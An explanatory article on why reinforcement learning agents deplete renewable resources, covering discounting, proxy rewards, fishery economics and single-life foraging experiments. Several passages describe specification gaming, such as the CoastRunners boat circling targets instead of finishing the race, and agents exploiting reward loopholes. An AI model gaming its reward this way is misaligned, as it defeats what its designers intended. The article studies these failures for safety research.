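# Proxy rewards and resource depletion: how reinforcement learning agents fail in open-ended survival environments

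## Rewards, proxies and renewable resources

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers often train such agents in simulated survival worlds, where the agent needs food, wood or water and the supply grows back only if enough of it remains. Some agents learn to maintain the supply, but others use it up even when this leaves them worse off. AI safety researchers are interested in this depletion because it is a small, measurable case of a more general problem, in which an agent earns the reward its designer specified in a way the designer did not want.

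A hypothetical agent lives beside an apple tree with four apples and earns one point for each apple it picks. If the agent picks an apple and then waits a step, the tree replaces it. If the agent picks on two steps in a row, the tree never grows another apple. An agent that picks whenever it can has four points after four steps and can never earn more. An agent that alternates between picking and waiting has only two points after four steps, but fifty after a hundred.

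### How an agent weighs now against later

At each step the agent observes the state of the world (how many apples hang on the tree, and whether it still grows new ones), takes an action (pick or wait) and receives a reward (one or zero). Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training changes that rule. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a technical overview of the field, Murphy (2024) distinguishes episodic tasks from continual tasks. An episodic task ends and starts again from a fresh world, and each run from start to end is called an episode. A continual task may go on forever.

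Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on. Usually each reward counts for less the later it comes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, stripping the tree earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. Picking at every other step earns more, because 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 and so on without end adds up to about 5.26. With γ = 0.5, stripping earns more, 1.88 compared with 1.33. The tree and the points are the same in both cases, and only γ differs. Stripping earns more when γ is below about 0.82, and picking at every other step earns more when γ is above it.

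Murphy interprets discounting by γ as assuming a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.5 therefore behaves as if it had an even chance of dying before it could pick again, and on that assumption stripping the tree is sensible.

The effective horizon, about 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is roughly how many steps ahead an agent considers when it chooses an action. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of γ = 0.99, which yields a horizon of about 100 steps. This is a rule of thumb, since a reward's weight declines gradually with delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, while one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. The agent will therefore give almost no weight to a famine that begins 500 steps after the overharvesting that caused it.

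Lengthening an agent's horizon can make its choices worse before it makes them better. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy problem in which one branch pays 10 at once and the other pays 0, then 50, then −50. Calculating the discounted returns shows that an agent with a discount factor γ below about 0.28 takes the 10, because it discounts the later 50 too heavily. Between about 0.28 and 0.72, it chooses the branch with the 50. Above 0.72, it gives the later loss enough weight to choose the 10 again. Overharvesting often follows the same pattern, with a gain soon and a loss somewhat later, and agents with intermediate horizons are then the ones that overharvest.

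Discounting has both a mathematical and a practical purpose. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a constant reward R that never stops adds up to infinity without discounting, but to R/(1 − γ) with it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that γ ought to come from the task, yet engineers commonly lower it to make training more stable, even when the objective has no discounting. An agent's γ may therefore reflect something the designer cares about, or it may have been chosen just to keep training stable.

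*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, one of two algorithms that recur in this field. PPO adjusts the policy directly. After the agent has acted for a while, the algorithm makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less so. It also removes the incentive to move any action's probability more than a set percentage from its old value in one round. The version that scored best in the paper's tests used a limit of 20%.

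*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, an algorithm built to play video games. DQN estimates the return that each available action would lead to, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The algorithm improves these estimates by replaying stored steps at random and moving each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

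### What the designer wants and what the agent earns

A reward of one point per apple matches the designer's true objective exactly if the goal is to collect as many apples as possible within a hundred steps. If the designer instead wants an orchard that still bears fruit next year, the same reward is a proxy, which stands in for the true objective and agrees with it only some of the time.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made this difference measurable in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each of their small, chessboard-like worlds has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which scores what the designers wanted. They call a task a specification problem when the two functions differ, and a robustness problem when the functions are identical but something else makes the task hard, such as a change of surroundings after training. Outside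 such constructed worlds, the performance function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for.

Designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or easier to optimise than the true objective, according to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). For example, a company that wants the users of its video site to be content can measure how long they watch but not how content they are. Mnih and colleagues made optimisation easier by replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that one set of training settings could serve several games. They acknowledged that their agent could then no longer tell a large reward from a small one. In a harvesting environment, the same change would make a single apple worth as much as a full basket. Proxies also result from a lack of foresight. *Effective Reward Specification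 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that designers check that a reward works in the situations they imagine, but the agent then reaches situations they did not imagine.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true objective, and it exists before training starts. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour in which the agent scores well on the proxy but does badly by the true objective.

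*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the familiar example of an agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

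A misspecified reward does not always produce gaming, so the two terms should be kept separate. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards across simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and the true objective suffered in five of them. In the Atari game, Riverraid, they rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game's score. The more capable agents mostly did well on both measures, since a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints. A flaw in the reward can also go unnoticed because a weak learner fails to find the loophole. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that a poorer algorithm may end up closer to what the designer intended than a very good one.

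### Stocks that regrow

A renewable resource has a stock, the amount present, and regrowth, the amount added per step. It is hard to manage because regrowth depends on the stock. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built an apple-gathering world on this principle in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. New apples appear faster in empty spots that have more unpicked apples nearby, and once the agents have cleared an area, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

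A harvest is sustainable if regrowth can replace it indefinitely. The same harvest rate may be sustainable for a large stock but deplete a small one. If a stock of a hundred fish grows by ten each step, an agent can take ten each step indefinitely. The same catch would wipe out a stock of twenty fish, which grows by only two, within three steps.

The point of no return is the moment after which no later restraint can save the resource or the agent. In HarvestPatch, a variant of the apple world from *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), apples grow in separate patches, and a patch never regrows after its last apple is taken, even if apples remain elsewhere. The agent can reach this point before the resource does. If an agent needs two apples per step to survive and the stock now regrows only one per step, the agent can no longer avoid starving,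 even though some apples remain.

Collecting the last apple in a HarvestPatch patch gives a reward of +1, the same as collecting the first, so the reward does not indicate that the patch is about to be depleted. Leaving the last apple brings no immediate reward, and brings a later one only if the patch regrows and every other player has left the apple alone too.

Small apple worlds isolate this problem, while open-ended environments present it alongside many others. Researchers use "open-ended" to describe large, varied worlds with many possible activities and no single final task. Survival games are useful for studying depletion in such worlds because hunger and thirst return, so the agent must keep securing supplies. Its actions also change the world it depends on, since cutting down a tree leaves fewer for later. And it can earn reward in so many ways that the designer cannot check them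 all beforehand. However, depletion is harder to explain in a large world, where an agent may run out of wood for several reasons at once. Leike and colleagues kept their worlds tiny partly to limit confounding factors.

### Four causes of depletion

Agents can deplete a renewable resource for four reasons. The reward may favour depletion, the learner may be short-sighted, the damage may become irreversible before the agent can learn from it, or other agents may take what one agent spares. Each cause needs a different fix, and knowing that the stock ran out is not enough to identify which one was responsible.

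The reward is at fault if even a perfect planner would deplete the resource. Such a planner knows all the rules of the world, has unlimited time to calculate, and follows the policy with the highest total reward over the whole task. If that policy empties the stock, a better algorithm will not help and the designer has to change the reward. Krakovna and colleagues similarly blame specification gaming in general on the misspecified task rather than on a flaw in the algorithm. The boat race looks like a clear case, since OpenAI reported that the circling boat scored more than it could have by completing the course normally.

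In the apple tree test, with an episode of exactly 100 steps, the planner picks an apple on every other step for 96 steps and then strips the tree in the last four, collecting 52 apples instead of 50. This hardly matters if the world resets anyway, but if the designer wanted the tree alive at the end, the reward was wrong. A trained agent that never discovered this strategy would only have hidden the error.

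The test also requires deciding whether the planner should discount future rewards. A fishery owner who can earn interest on today's sales has a reason to prefer fish now, so the planner should discount as the owner does. Catching all the fish may then be the best plan, depending on how the discount rate compares with the stock's growth rate. If the discount factor γ is used only to stabilize training, the planner should ignore it. Leike and colleagues took this approach, using no discounting in the tasks but training the agents with a γ of 0.99. People can reasonably disagree about which case applies to a given experiment, and their choice affects what they blame for the depletion.

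In large worlds, nobody can compute the optimal policy. An easier check is to write a policy by hand that limits its resource use and see whether it earns more than the trained agent under the same reward. If it does, the agent's depletion was not the best way to earn that reward, though some other depleting policy might still beat both.

A short-sighted learner's reward would eventually reflect the harm of depletion, but that harm never influences its decisions. The obvious cause is a low γ. Limited memory can be another. The DQN of Mnih and colleagues kept only its most recent million frames and gave important events no special protection, so it could lose its record of a rare collapse. The update rule can also contribute. PPO commonly learns from stretches of play much shorter than an episode, and it accounts for what happens after a stretch only through the agent's own estimate of how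 good the final state was. The update therefore overlooks an empty orchard if that estimate does not take it into account.

Irreversible damage is a separate problem, because even an agent with a sound reward and a long horizon has to learn how the world works. Unlike a perfect planner, it may discover that the last apple matters only by picking it. In the world of Perolat and colleagues, the orchard is restored every episode, so the agent can ruin it many times while learning, but an agent with a single lifetime has only one orchard. Leike and colleagues pose the same problem with an island robot that breaks if it touches the water. They require the robot to avoid the water during training as well as afterwards, and note that the usual exploration methods cannot guarantee this because they rely on random actions.

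Finally, an agent may face a commons problem, in which each agent gains from taking more but all share the loss from depletion. Perolat and colleagues trained DQN agents both alone and in groups. Unlike the invented agent that strips its tree, the lone agent learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible policy. In the groups, agents that had become good at gathering apples went through a long period in which they stripped the orchard in every episode. The comparison is imperfect because the lone agent had a smaller map, but the reward per apple and the learning algorithm were the same. The perfect planner should therefore be alone in the world or control every agent. If it controls only one harvester among many, and the others take whatever it leaves on the tree, it will also pick as fast as it can.

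## One harvester and one fish stock: when exhausting the resource earns the most reward

An agent can earn the most reward by emptying a stock, even when nobody else is harvesting it. This depends mainly on how fast the stock grows compared with how heavily the agent discounts the future. A model with one agent and one fish population is enough to derive the condition.

### When a fish is worth leaving

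Each step begins with a stock of s fish. The agent catches h fish, receives a reward equal to h, and leaves x = s − h in the water. The remaining stock grows by g(x), so the next step begins with x + g(x) fish. For now, fishing carries no penalty, and the agent can catch the entire stock in one step.

Consider one extra fish. Catching it now earns 1. If the agent leaves it, the next stock is larger by 1 + g′(x), where g′(x) is the extra regrowth that one more fish brings. The agent can catch all of that a step later, but by then each unit counts for only γ. Leaving the fish therefore pays only if

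γ(1 + g′(x)) ≥ 1, which is the same as g′(x) ≥ 1/γ − 1.

The quantity 1/γ − 1 works like an interest rate. With γ = 0.99 it is about 1% per step, so if leaving a fish in the water adds less than 1% of a fish per step through regrowth, the agent earns more discounted reward by catching it now.

In the simplest models of fish populations, an extra fish adds the most growth when the stock is small, because fish in a crowded population compete for food. The agent should keep the stock at the size where the last fish left adds growth of 1/γ − 1. If the stock is above this size, the agent catches the surplus immediately, and if it is below, the agent stops fishing until the stock recovers. But if even the population's fastest growth rate is below 1/γ − 1, the best policy is to catch everything in the first step.

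This argument looks only one step ahead, but it holds over the whole future. Writing each catch as the stock minus what the agent leaves turns the return into

G = s₀ + Σ γᵗ[γ(xₜ + g(xₜ)) − xₜ]

where s₀ is the initial stock and xₜ is the amount left at step t. The first term is what the agent gets by catching everything at once. Each bracket is the gain or loss from leaving xₜ fish for one more step. If no amount makes the bracket positive, nothing beats catching everything at once.

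### A slow-growing fishery

The numbers in this example are an illustrative calculation from the rule above, not results from a published study. Suppose the fish follow logistic growth, g(x) = rx(1 − x/K). A small population then grows at nearly the rate r, and growth stops at the carrying capacity K, the largest population the water can support. Let r = 0.05 and K = 100. Since g′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K), setting it equal to 1/γ − 1 gives the best standing stock:

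x* = (K/2)(1 − (1/γ − 1)/r)

If the result is negative, the best standing stock is zero.

| Discount factor γ | Growth rate needed per step | Best standing stock | Catch per step once there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 49 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 40 | 1.20 |
| 0.96 | 4.2% | 8 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 0 | 0 |

Emptying the fishery maximises the agent's discounted return whenever γ is below 1/1.05, or about 0.952. An agent that reduces the stock from 100 to 50 and then catches only the regrowth needs 40 more steps to match the total catch of an agent that took all 100 at once. With γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is about 20 steps, so most of those later catches add little to the return. Keeping 50 fish has a discounted return of about 74, compared with 100 for emptying the fishery. If the designer picked 0.95 only to stabilise training, that choice has made the agent short-sighted,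 because keeping 50 fish earns more when the same reward is not discounted.

Near the threshold, the two policies earn almost the same reward. At γ = 0.96 the best policy keeps about eight fish, but starting from a full stock it earns less than 1% more than catching everything. A learner whose estimates are off by a few per cent could therefore easily wipe out the population.

The best standing stock also depends on the length of a step. Suppose the 5% growth rate is per year and the designer switches from yearly to monthly decisions but leaves γ at 0.99. The fish now grow by at most about 0.4% per step, which is below the 1% the rule still requires, so the best standing stock falls from 40 to zero even though the fish and the reward are unchanged. Training in the survival game Craftax commonly uses γ = 0.99, so the same 1% threshold applies there. A pasture with 0.5% regrowth per step, as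 in one foraging environment, would fall below that threshold if the rate applied to the whole stock.

### Clark's extinction result

Clark (1973) derived a condition of this kind for the owner of an animal population in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*. Economists had mostly blamed overfishing on competition between fishers, but in a *Science* article the same year, Clark argued that even a sole owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" (quoted in University of Washington, *Contrarian approach could mean more fish*, 2007). The owner could earn more by selling the animals and investing the money than by leaving them to breed.

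Clark assumed an owner with secure property rights, who maximises discounted profit and whose profit rises in proportion to the catch. Slow growth alone is not enough for extinction. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, Sinn (1982) points out that Clark's work also requires the price of an animal to exceed the cost of catching it, even as the stock falls to zero. Catching costs also raise the discount rate at which extinction becomes the best policy, because leaving fish in the water makes later catches cheaper. This fits the threshold in Clark's *Science* article, where extinction follows if the discount rate exceeds twice the population's maximum reproductive potential.

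Sinn was replying to a model by the economist Vernon Smith, in which a sufficiently slow-growing species went extinct. He kept the rest of the model but changed how the catch depends on labour and stock. If fish are scattered across the ocean, each fisher catches less as the stock shrinks, and the cost of catching the last fish rises without limit. In Sinn's example, a fisher's output is Q^β, where Q is the stock and β is a positive number. Fishing stops paying once Q falls to (w/p)^(1/β), where w is what the fisher could earn elsewhere and p is the price of fish. The owner leaves at least that many fish forever, however slowly they breed. Sinn allows that herding species such as the Peruvian anchovy may be an exception, since they can remain easy to catch even when few are left.

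Many reinforcement learning environments satisfy Clark's cost condition automatically. In the apple worlds, for example, picking the last apple has no cost. However, if the agent has to search for apples, the steps it takes are a cost that rises as apples become scarce. The stock may therefore be safer from depletion on a large map with scattered food than on a small map with the same regrowth and reward.

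Economists dispute how often Clark's conditions hold. According to the University of Washington page, Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and a co-author reached the contrary conclusion in 2007 with revised calculations of fishing effort. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (1979), Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser relaxed the assumption that benefits rise in proportion to the catch, which matters for survival agents because a tenth meal in one day is worth less than the first. They found that extinction is still optimal when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, but only if the initial stock is small.

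A patient owner can also have reason to harvest a population to extinction. Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* considers species with a minimum viable stock, below which the population cannot sustain itself. Extinction is then optimal from a small enough initial stock, whatever the discount rate. In the formula for the return, the bracket is negative for any stock below that minimum, because the fish the agent leaves decline in number by the next step. When an agent eats the last of a collapsing stock, an experimenter should therefore check whether the stock could still have recovered, because if it could not, the agent made its mistake earlier.

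### What happens when the episode ends

The formula so far assumes that fishing can go on forever. If an episode ends after a fixed number of steps and the agent gets no reward for what remains, the best policy takes everything at the end, as with the apple tree. In the logistic fishery without discounting, the best plan for 100 steps reduces the stock from 100 to 50, catches 1.25 fish per step, and takes the remaining fish at the end. This plan catches about 224 fish, compared with 174 for an agent that leaves the last 50 behind. In a 10,000-step episode, the final harvest adds only 0.4% to the total catch.

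A designer who wants fish at the end can give the agent a final reward for each fish left, but that reward has to be worth at least as much to the agent as catching the fish.

A more easily overlooked problem is how the learning algorithm treats the end of an episode. DQN and many other algorithms count the estimated value of the next state in each update. That value should be zero if the agent has died, but the algorithm should still include it if the designer stopped the simulation to start a new one, because the fishery would have kept producing fish. If the algorithm treats this interruption as a death, the agent learns to place no value on the rewards that would have followed.

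In the logistic fishery with γ = 0.99, suppose the last step before a time limit begins with 41.1 fish. Taking the regrowth of 1.2 and leaving the rest is worth about 120 if the fishery continues, because the agent can keep catching 1.2 per step. Taking everything is worth 41.1. If the algorithm sets the value of future rewards to zero at the time limit, taking only the regrowth is worth just 1.2, so taking everything looks far better.

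The error can affect the whole episode if the agent observes the stock but not the time, because it then can't distinguish the last step from any other step with the same stock. In 20-step episodes, about one update in 20 would wrongly set the value of future rewards to zero. On average, this has the same effect as multiplying γ by 0.95, which reduces it from 0.99 to about 0.94. This is below the threshold of 0.952, so the agent would learn to empty the fishery immediately, even though keeping 40 fish is the better policy at γ = 0.99.

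The opposite error occurs when the algorithm treats death as an interruption. It then credits an agent that starves after eating its whole food supply with future rewards the agent will never receive. If the software also records the first state of the next episode as the state after death, dying appears to restock the fishery, and the agent may learn to starve in order to get more fish.

Assigning zero value to everything after a time limit is correct if the limit is part of the task. Someone whose fishing licence expires after 20 seasons, and who does not care what happens to the fishery later, gains nothing from fish left in the water when the licence expires. In that case, the agent should observe how many seasons remain, since the best action depends on it.

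### Trained harvesters that hold back

Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, built a small harvesting environment in which the stock grows logistically. The stock has six to nine levels, depending on the version, and changes partly at random. At each step the agent can harvest nothing, 80% or 120% of the most that the stock can regrow in one step, so repeatedly choosing the largest harvest depletes it. The reward equals the harvest, but drops to a tenth of that if the stock is at its lowest level before or after the step. The larger harvest always gives a higher immediate reward.

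Barfuss and Mann used a growth rate of 0.8 and γ = 0.9. At that γ, the rule for a single harvester requires growth of only 11% per step, so it predicts restraint, although it applies only roughly to a world with three possible harvests. They calculated the average course of learning directly instead of letting an agent learn from random experiences, and repeated the calculation from 100 random starting policies for each way of perceiving the stock. This removes most of the bad luck that an ordinary learner faces. The resource can also recover from its lowest level if the agent stops harvesting.

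The learner's average reward matched that of the best policy for γ = 0.9 with eight stock levels and was within about 1.5% of it with other numbers of levels. The best policy depends on γ, and Barfuss and Mann compare two cases, γ = 0.9 and the fully patient limit, in which the agent weighs all future rewards equally. The best policies for the two cases earned the same average reward with seven levels, and the fully patient policy earned about 2% more with eight or nine. With six levels, the paper lists the fully patient policy as earning 25% more than the learner, but this is so far from the other results that it may be a misprint. Apart from that figure, the agent's short-sightedness reduced its average reward very little.

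Barfuss and Mann also tested agents that could not distinguish some neighbouring stock levels. In most cases the agent learned roughly 10% faster but ended up with less reward, though a few of the coarser views gave about 1% more reward than seeing every level. The fastest learners generally confused the two lowest levels but could tell both from the level above. Throwing away information cannot help a perfectly rational agent. It could help here because the agent was learning to maximise discounted reward, while success was measured by average reward, and the helpful views made the agent behave as if it were more patient than its γ implied. Barfuss and Mann found no clear pattern in which views helped across the four sizes, so coarse perception is an unreliable remedy for depletion.

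In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues tested a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm on a fishery whose best policy is known from theory. Each year the agent observes the stock and sets a catch quota, and its reward is the amount of fish actually caught. Growth varies randomly from year to year. The best policy is of the same kind as in the simple model: stop fishing when the stock is below a target, and catch the surplus when it is above. The target here was 0.5 in the model's units.

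The agent learned using TD3, an algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range, such as the size of a quota. It had no information about how the fish population grows and had to learn from simulated fishing. Across 100 simulated runs, its total reward was indistinguishable from that of the best policy. It correctly stopped fishing when the stock was below the target, and it kept the stock slightly higher than optimal. Its quotas were furthest below the best ones when the stock was large, which seldom happened in the simulations.

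This is good evidence that standard algorithms do not always deplete a resource when the reward is the amount harvested. But the slightly larger stock is not evidence of caution, because reward changes very little near the best stock. In the logistic example, leaving 45 or 55 fish instead of 50 reduces the catch per step by only 1%. An agent can therefore settle somewhat above or below the optimum with little loss of reward, and the reward does not favour the larger, safer stock. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also warn that good results required careful choice of the algorithm and its settings, even in such simple environments.

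Lapeyrolerie and colleagues' second experiment involved damage that is much harder to undo. An ecosystem's surroundings gradually worsen until it suddenly collapses into a poor state, and recovery requires better conditions than those at which it collapsed. The agent can pay to slow or reverse the decline, and its reward is the benefit from a healthy ecosystem minus this cost. The researchers compared TD3 with a simple rule that spends just enough each year to cancel further decline. The rule left the ecosystem so close to the threshold that random variation eventually pushed most runs over it. TD3 spent more at first and earned less, but had overtaken the rule by about step 200. It usually rescued the ecosystem after a collapse, and it stopped intervening in only three of 100 runs, after the ecosystem had deteriorated severely.

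TD3 could therefore learn to accept an early loss for a much later benefit. But the task was easier than many harvesting problems in one respect, because the reward included the health of the ecosystem at every step. In the fishery, the agent had to learn the value of the stock only from future catches.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also applied their fishery agent to records of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The stock declined sharply over this period, while catches fell only slowly. The agent would have set lower quotas and eventually closed the fishery until the stock recovered. Nobody can tell from the records whether this would have worked, because those quotas were never used.

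All of these fishery results treat the catch as the true objective. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, point out that the same fishery could be modelled as part of a larger ecosystem, which would change the policy the agent learns. For example, if the designer also cares about seabirds that eat the fish, an agent that reaches the known optimum for catch may still leave too few fish for the birds.

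## Foraging and tree-cutting agents that learn in a single lifetime

The fishery agents could practise on simulated stocks and restart with a new one after a mistake. An agent that learns without resets has one continuous life, so the damage it does while learning persists. Researchers have tested such agents in a pasture, where a forager gathers food to stay alive, and in a small forest, where an agent earns a point for each tree it cuts down. In both worlds, agents typically wiped out the resource before they learned to harvest less.

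### The sustainable foraging problem

Aishwaryaprajna and Peter Lewis proposed the sustainable foraging problem in 2023. Agents gather from a resource that grows in proportion to how much remains, and each agent uses energy to stay alive. The problem has three types of environment. In a forest, the resource grows so fast that the agents survive however much they gather. In a desert, it grows so slowly that they die whatever they do. In a pasture, they survive only if they don't take too much too quickly.

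In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem*, Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024) asked whether an agent could learn to be moderate within one life in the pasture. They compare this task to "wicked" problems such as climate change, where a failed attempt has irreversible consequences and nobody can start over. At each step the agent picks either a greedy action, which gathers regardless of need, or a moderate one, which gathers only if the agent's energy is below a threshold.

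Their pasture starts with 500 units of resource per agent and grows by a factor of 1.005 per step. An agent starts with 100 units of energy, gathers at most 5 per step and uses 2 to stay alive. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of its energy. The moderate threshold was 50 in the first experiments.

With the other numbers unchanged, the growth rate determines whether this world is a forest, a pasture or a desert. At 1% per step it would be a forest, because 500 units would regrow the 5 that a greedy agent takes. Below about 0.34% it would be a desert, because even an agent that gathered nothing until it was nearly dead would find too little regrowth to live on. The pasture's rate of 0.5% lies between the two.

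Payne and colleagues first ran two agents with fixed behaviour 30 times each, for 1,000 steps per run. The moderate agent used the pasture sustainably, while the greedy agent emptied it and starved.

### How late a greedy forager can stop

The numbers below show when the greedy agent can no longer avoid failure. They are calculated from the rules, not taken from the paper's results. Payne and colleagues don't specify whether the stock grows before or after the agent gathers, but the order changes the step numbers by no more than about one.

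Regrowth is 0.5% of the stock, so it replaces the 2 units an agent needs to survive only if the stock is at least 400. A greedy agent depletes the stock below that level early.

| Step | Stock | Agent's energy | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 | Regrowth of 2.5 exceeds living costs of 2 |
| 37 | 399 | 211 | Regrowth no longer covers living costs |
| 109 | 139 | 427 | Last chance to stop gathering and recover |
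| 139 | 0 | 517 | Stock is empty |
| 398 | 0 | 0 | Agent starves |

The agent can still recover after step 37 because it has stored energy. If it stops gathering at step 109, it can live for another 213 steps on its 427 units, and in that time the stock nearly triples, from 139 to just over 400. If it stops one or two steps later, it starves before the stock has recovered enough to support it. An agent that can only switch to the moderate action has to do so by about step 103, because it starts gathering again when its energy falls below 50.

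The agent's reward keeps rising during this period. Each greedy step adds 3 units of energy after subtracting what the agent uses to stay alive, so the reward first falls when the stock runs out, around step 139. By then, the last chance to recover passed about 30 steps ago, so an agent that learned only from drops in its reward could not learn in time. The stock starts falling at the first step, so an agent that observes the stock and can work out what the decline means has a warning.

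### What single foragers learned

Payne and colleagues tested two learning methods. The first was neuroevolution, which breeds neural networks instead of calculating how to adjust one. Each agent keeps 30 networks, each with a fitness score, and picks one to choose its action, favouring fitter networks. The algorithm then updates that network's fitness with the reward from the action, combines two fit networks into a new one with small random changes, and discards the least fit. Because this happens at every step, the agent can learn within one life.

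This method credits a network with the energy the agent has now, even if earlier networks gathered most of it. A network that empties the pasture loses no fitness when the agent starves 250 steps later, unless the agent is using that network again by then. The method never estimates future rewards, so it has no discount factor to raise.

The lone neuroevolution agent quickly learned to be greedy and exhausted the pasture. It then chose the moderate action more often, but too late to save the pasture. Payne and colleagues say they would not have expected these agents to find a sustainable strategy, since the agents have information only about the current step and an incentive to maximise immediate reward.

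The second method was a deep recurrent Q-network, a version of DQN with memory, although according to the paper the network had no memory layer in the first experiments. Unlike neuroevolution, Q-learning estimates future rewards as well as the present one. Its agents also became greedier, but more slowly, and 16% of them survived all 1,000 steps because they failed to learn the greedy strategy. Krakovna and colleagues warned about such cases, in which a poor learner ends up closer to the designer's intention than a good one. Judged only by survival rates, the Q-network would seem to be the more prudent method.

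A longer horizon might not have saved the other 84%. A high γ gives distant rewards more weight, but the agent still has to estimate those rewards correctly. Before the collapse, a Q-learning agent has only seen steps on which gathering increased its energy and nothing bad followed, so it has had no chance to learn from experience that an empty pasture is worth little.

The networks are also handicapped because their inputs don't include the agent's own energy, which the right action depends on heavily. The inputs do include the stock, the number of living agents, how many are gathering, and how many chose each threshold on the last step. With 139 units in the pasture, an agent with 427 units of energy can wait for the pasture to recover, while one with 50 units will die whatever it does. The network could not directly distinguish these situations.

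Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis had earlier trained foragers episodically. The algorithm changed a network's weights at the end of each life and kept the change only if the total reward for the life had increased. According to Payne and colleagues, a single agent trained this way became moderate after dying in a few early episodes, and stayed moderate.

That result suggests a lone agent can learn restraint in this pasture, but it doesn't show why the online agents failed. Episodic training gave the agent more lives and scored each network over a whole life instead of a single step, and either change could explain the restraint. To separate them, an experimenter could give the online agents a fresh pasture after each death while still scoring their networks step by step. If the agents kept emptying the pasture, the cause would be the update rule, whereas if they learned restraint, it would be that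 one life gives too little chance to learn.

### Adding memory

Payne and colleagues then replaced the first layer of each network with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries information from one observation to the next. It received the last 25 observations, so the agent could react to a falling stock as well as a low one. They also gave the agent more actions, with moderate thresholds of 30, 50 and 80, and tested the same actions without an LSTM for comparison.

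Without the LSTM, most single agents still became greedy and died. With it, the neuroevolution agents preferred greedy actions at first, but took fewer of them as the stock fell and settled on a mix of greedy and moderate actions that kept the pasture alive. The Q-network agents were less greedy from the start and adopted moderate strategies in most runs. A minority of agents with an LSTM still starved.

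Payne and colleagues conclude that the memory helped agents recognise the effect of their actions on the pasture. This is consistent with the behaviour of the neuroevolution agents, which changed what they were doing before the pasture was depleted. But the LSTM may also have helped agents estimate their energy level, which is missing from their inputs, because a record of the last 25 steps shows roughly how much an agent has been gathering. The evidence for the Q-network is weaker still, since some of its agents had already survived without memory by learning too slowly to become greedy, and a more complicated network could have slowed learning further. Adding energy to the inputs of the simpler network would be an easy way to check whether the LSTM helped by providing information about energy.

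### Ten foragers in one pasture

Groups of ten did much worse. Agents trained with either method learned to be greedy, and all of them died. Neuroevolution agents with the LSTM became less greedy as the stock declined and lived longer, but they lasted the full 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs, about four out of 30.

The arithmetic shows why restraint is harder to learn here. Ten agents share 5,000 units, so the pasture per agent is the same as before. The pasture can support two permanently greedy agents if the other eight are moderate from the start. With three greedy agents and seven moderate ones, it runs out near step 500. The moderate agents have only about 50 units of energy each and starve within about 30 steps, while the greedy agents have saved around 1,600 units each and live until about step 1,300.

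An agent also does better by being greedy when all the others are greedy. A single moderate agent among nine greedy ones would die near step 180, while the greedy agents would live past step 400. So an agent that understands the pasture correctly and plans well over its whole life could still choose to be greedy. This is a commons problem, and memory does not remove it. Payne and colleagues also conclude that the LSTM helps a lone agent balance short-term and long-term rewards, but not an agent in a group where defectors get more reward.

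### Is the logarithm of energy a bad reward?

Payne and colleagues mostly blame the single agents' failure on attention to immediate reward. But they also say that rewarding the logarithm of energy makes agents try to gather as much as they can. If the designer's true objective is survival, the reward might also be at fault.

A perfect planner would have little trouble with this problem. Over 1,000 steps, using natural logarithms with no discounting and no reward after death, a permanently greedy agent earns about 2,140 and a permanently moderate agent earns about 3,920. The logarithm matters because it makes each extra unit of energy worth less than the last. If the reward were energy itself, the greedy agent would earn about 110,000, despite being dead for 600 of the 1,000 steps, and the moderate agent would earn about 51,000.

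The paper mentions no upper limit on the stock. If there is none, the planner can do better than either fixed behaviour. While the agent is moderate, the stock grows, passing 1,000 units around step 280. From then on, regrowth replaces all 5 units that a greedy agent takes. An agent that switches to greed at that point earns about 6,000 over the run without endangering the pasture. Greedy actions late in a run are therefore not necessarily mistakes, and an experimenter should check the stock before counting them as such.

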